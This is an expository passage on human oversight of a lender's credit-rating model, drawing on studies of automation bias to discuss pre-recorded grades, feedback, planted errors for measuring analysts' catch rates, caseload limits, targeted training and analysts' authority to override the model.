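Some evidence from lending supports recording a grade before seeing the model's rating. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, doing so raised the average score from 0.802 to 0.813, a small but statistically significant gain. Participants' first estimates also scored higher than those of people who never saw the model (0.799 against 0.757), apparently because seeing its estimates on earlier cases had taught them what a reasonable answer looked like. In the task about defendants, recording an estimate first reduced the racial gap in the model's influence by about four-fifths. The final estimates still scored below the model alone, so these results do not show that human review is worthwhile.

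Feedback can make reviewers' judgments worse. In the same experiment, showing participants the outcome after each loan lowered their score from 0.802 to 0.779. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study nevertheless asked for feedback on whether their decisions were right, and a lender can give a more useful kind. For example, it could tell an analyst that later reviews supported 22 of last year's 40 overrides, and that most of the other 18 were upgrades of retailers. With totals like these, the analyst avoids drawing a lesson from one borrower's luck, which is what misled Green and Chen's participants.

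Planted errors are common in airport security, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In laboratory searches, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that short periods with many targets and immediate feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. This worked largely by making people more willing to report a target, which also raises false alarms. Analysts who expect planted errors might likewise override correct ratings more often. If attention fades as quickly as it seemed to in *Looks Fine to Me*, occasional planted errors will do little to keep analysts alert.

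Planted errors are more useful as a measurement, because the lender knows the right answer. If analysts find 18 of 30, their catch rate is probably between about 42 and 75 per cent. The lender can measure the false override rate in the same way, using unaltered cases that a second analyst has already checked. The lender has to remove the planted errors before anyone uses the ratings.

The evidence here for limiting caseloads is indirect, including Chen and colleagues' finding that tired officers made less profitable decisions. Suppose a lender has 220 hours to review 110 cases, 33 of which have wrong model ratings. Its analysts catch 60 per cent of errors when they spend four hours on a case, but only 35 per cent when they spend two. At either pace, they wrongly change 15 per cent of correct ratings. If they review all 110 cases at two hours each, they correct about 12 ratings and spoil about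 12. If they review a random half at four hours each, they correct about 10 and spoil about 6. These numbers are invented, but a lender can measure its own rates with planted errors.

General warnings about a model have not worked well. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals were warned that the generic model could lead to discrimination but followed it no less than the fair one. Training that names a specific check may work better, since Lu's evaluators improved when they could look for contradictions in the algorithm's reasons. Telling analysts that the model can be wrong about manufacturers gives them nothing to act on, so training could instead tell them to check whose debt is in the leverage figure when a manufacturer has a finance subsidiary.

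Analysts also need the authority to disagree with the model. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), recommends letting operators act independently without fear of repercussions, according to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025). The closest test of this recommendation in lending is Costello and colleagues' experiment, in which suppliers with more freedom to change recommended credit limits had fewer late payments. Authority may also reduce distrust. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

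But the American judges in Green's examples had full authority to disagree, and many used it badly. A lender that protects analysts from penalties should therefore still review how they use their authority. It can hold them responsible for overriding the model without citing a source or confirming its rating without a check, but not for a well-documented decision that turns out badly.
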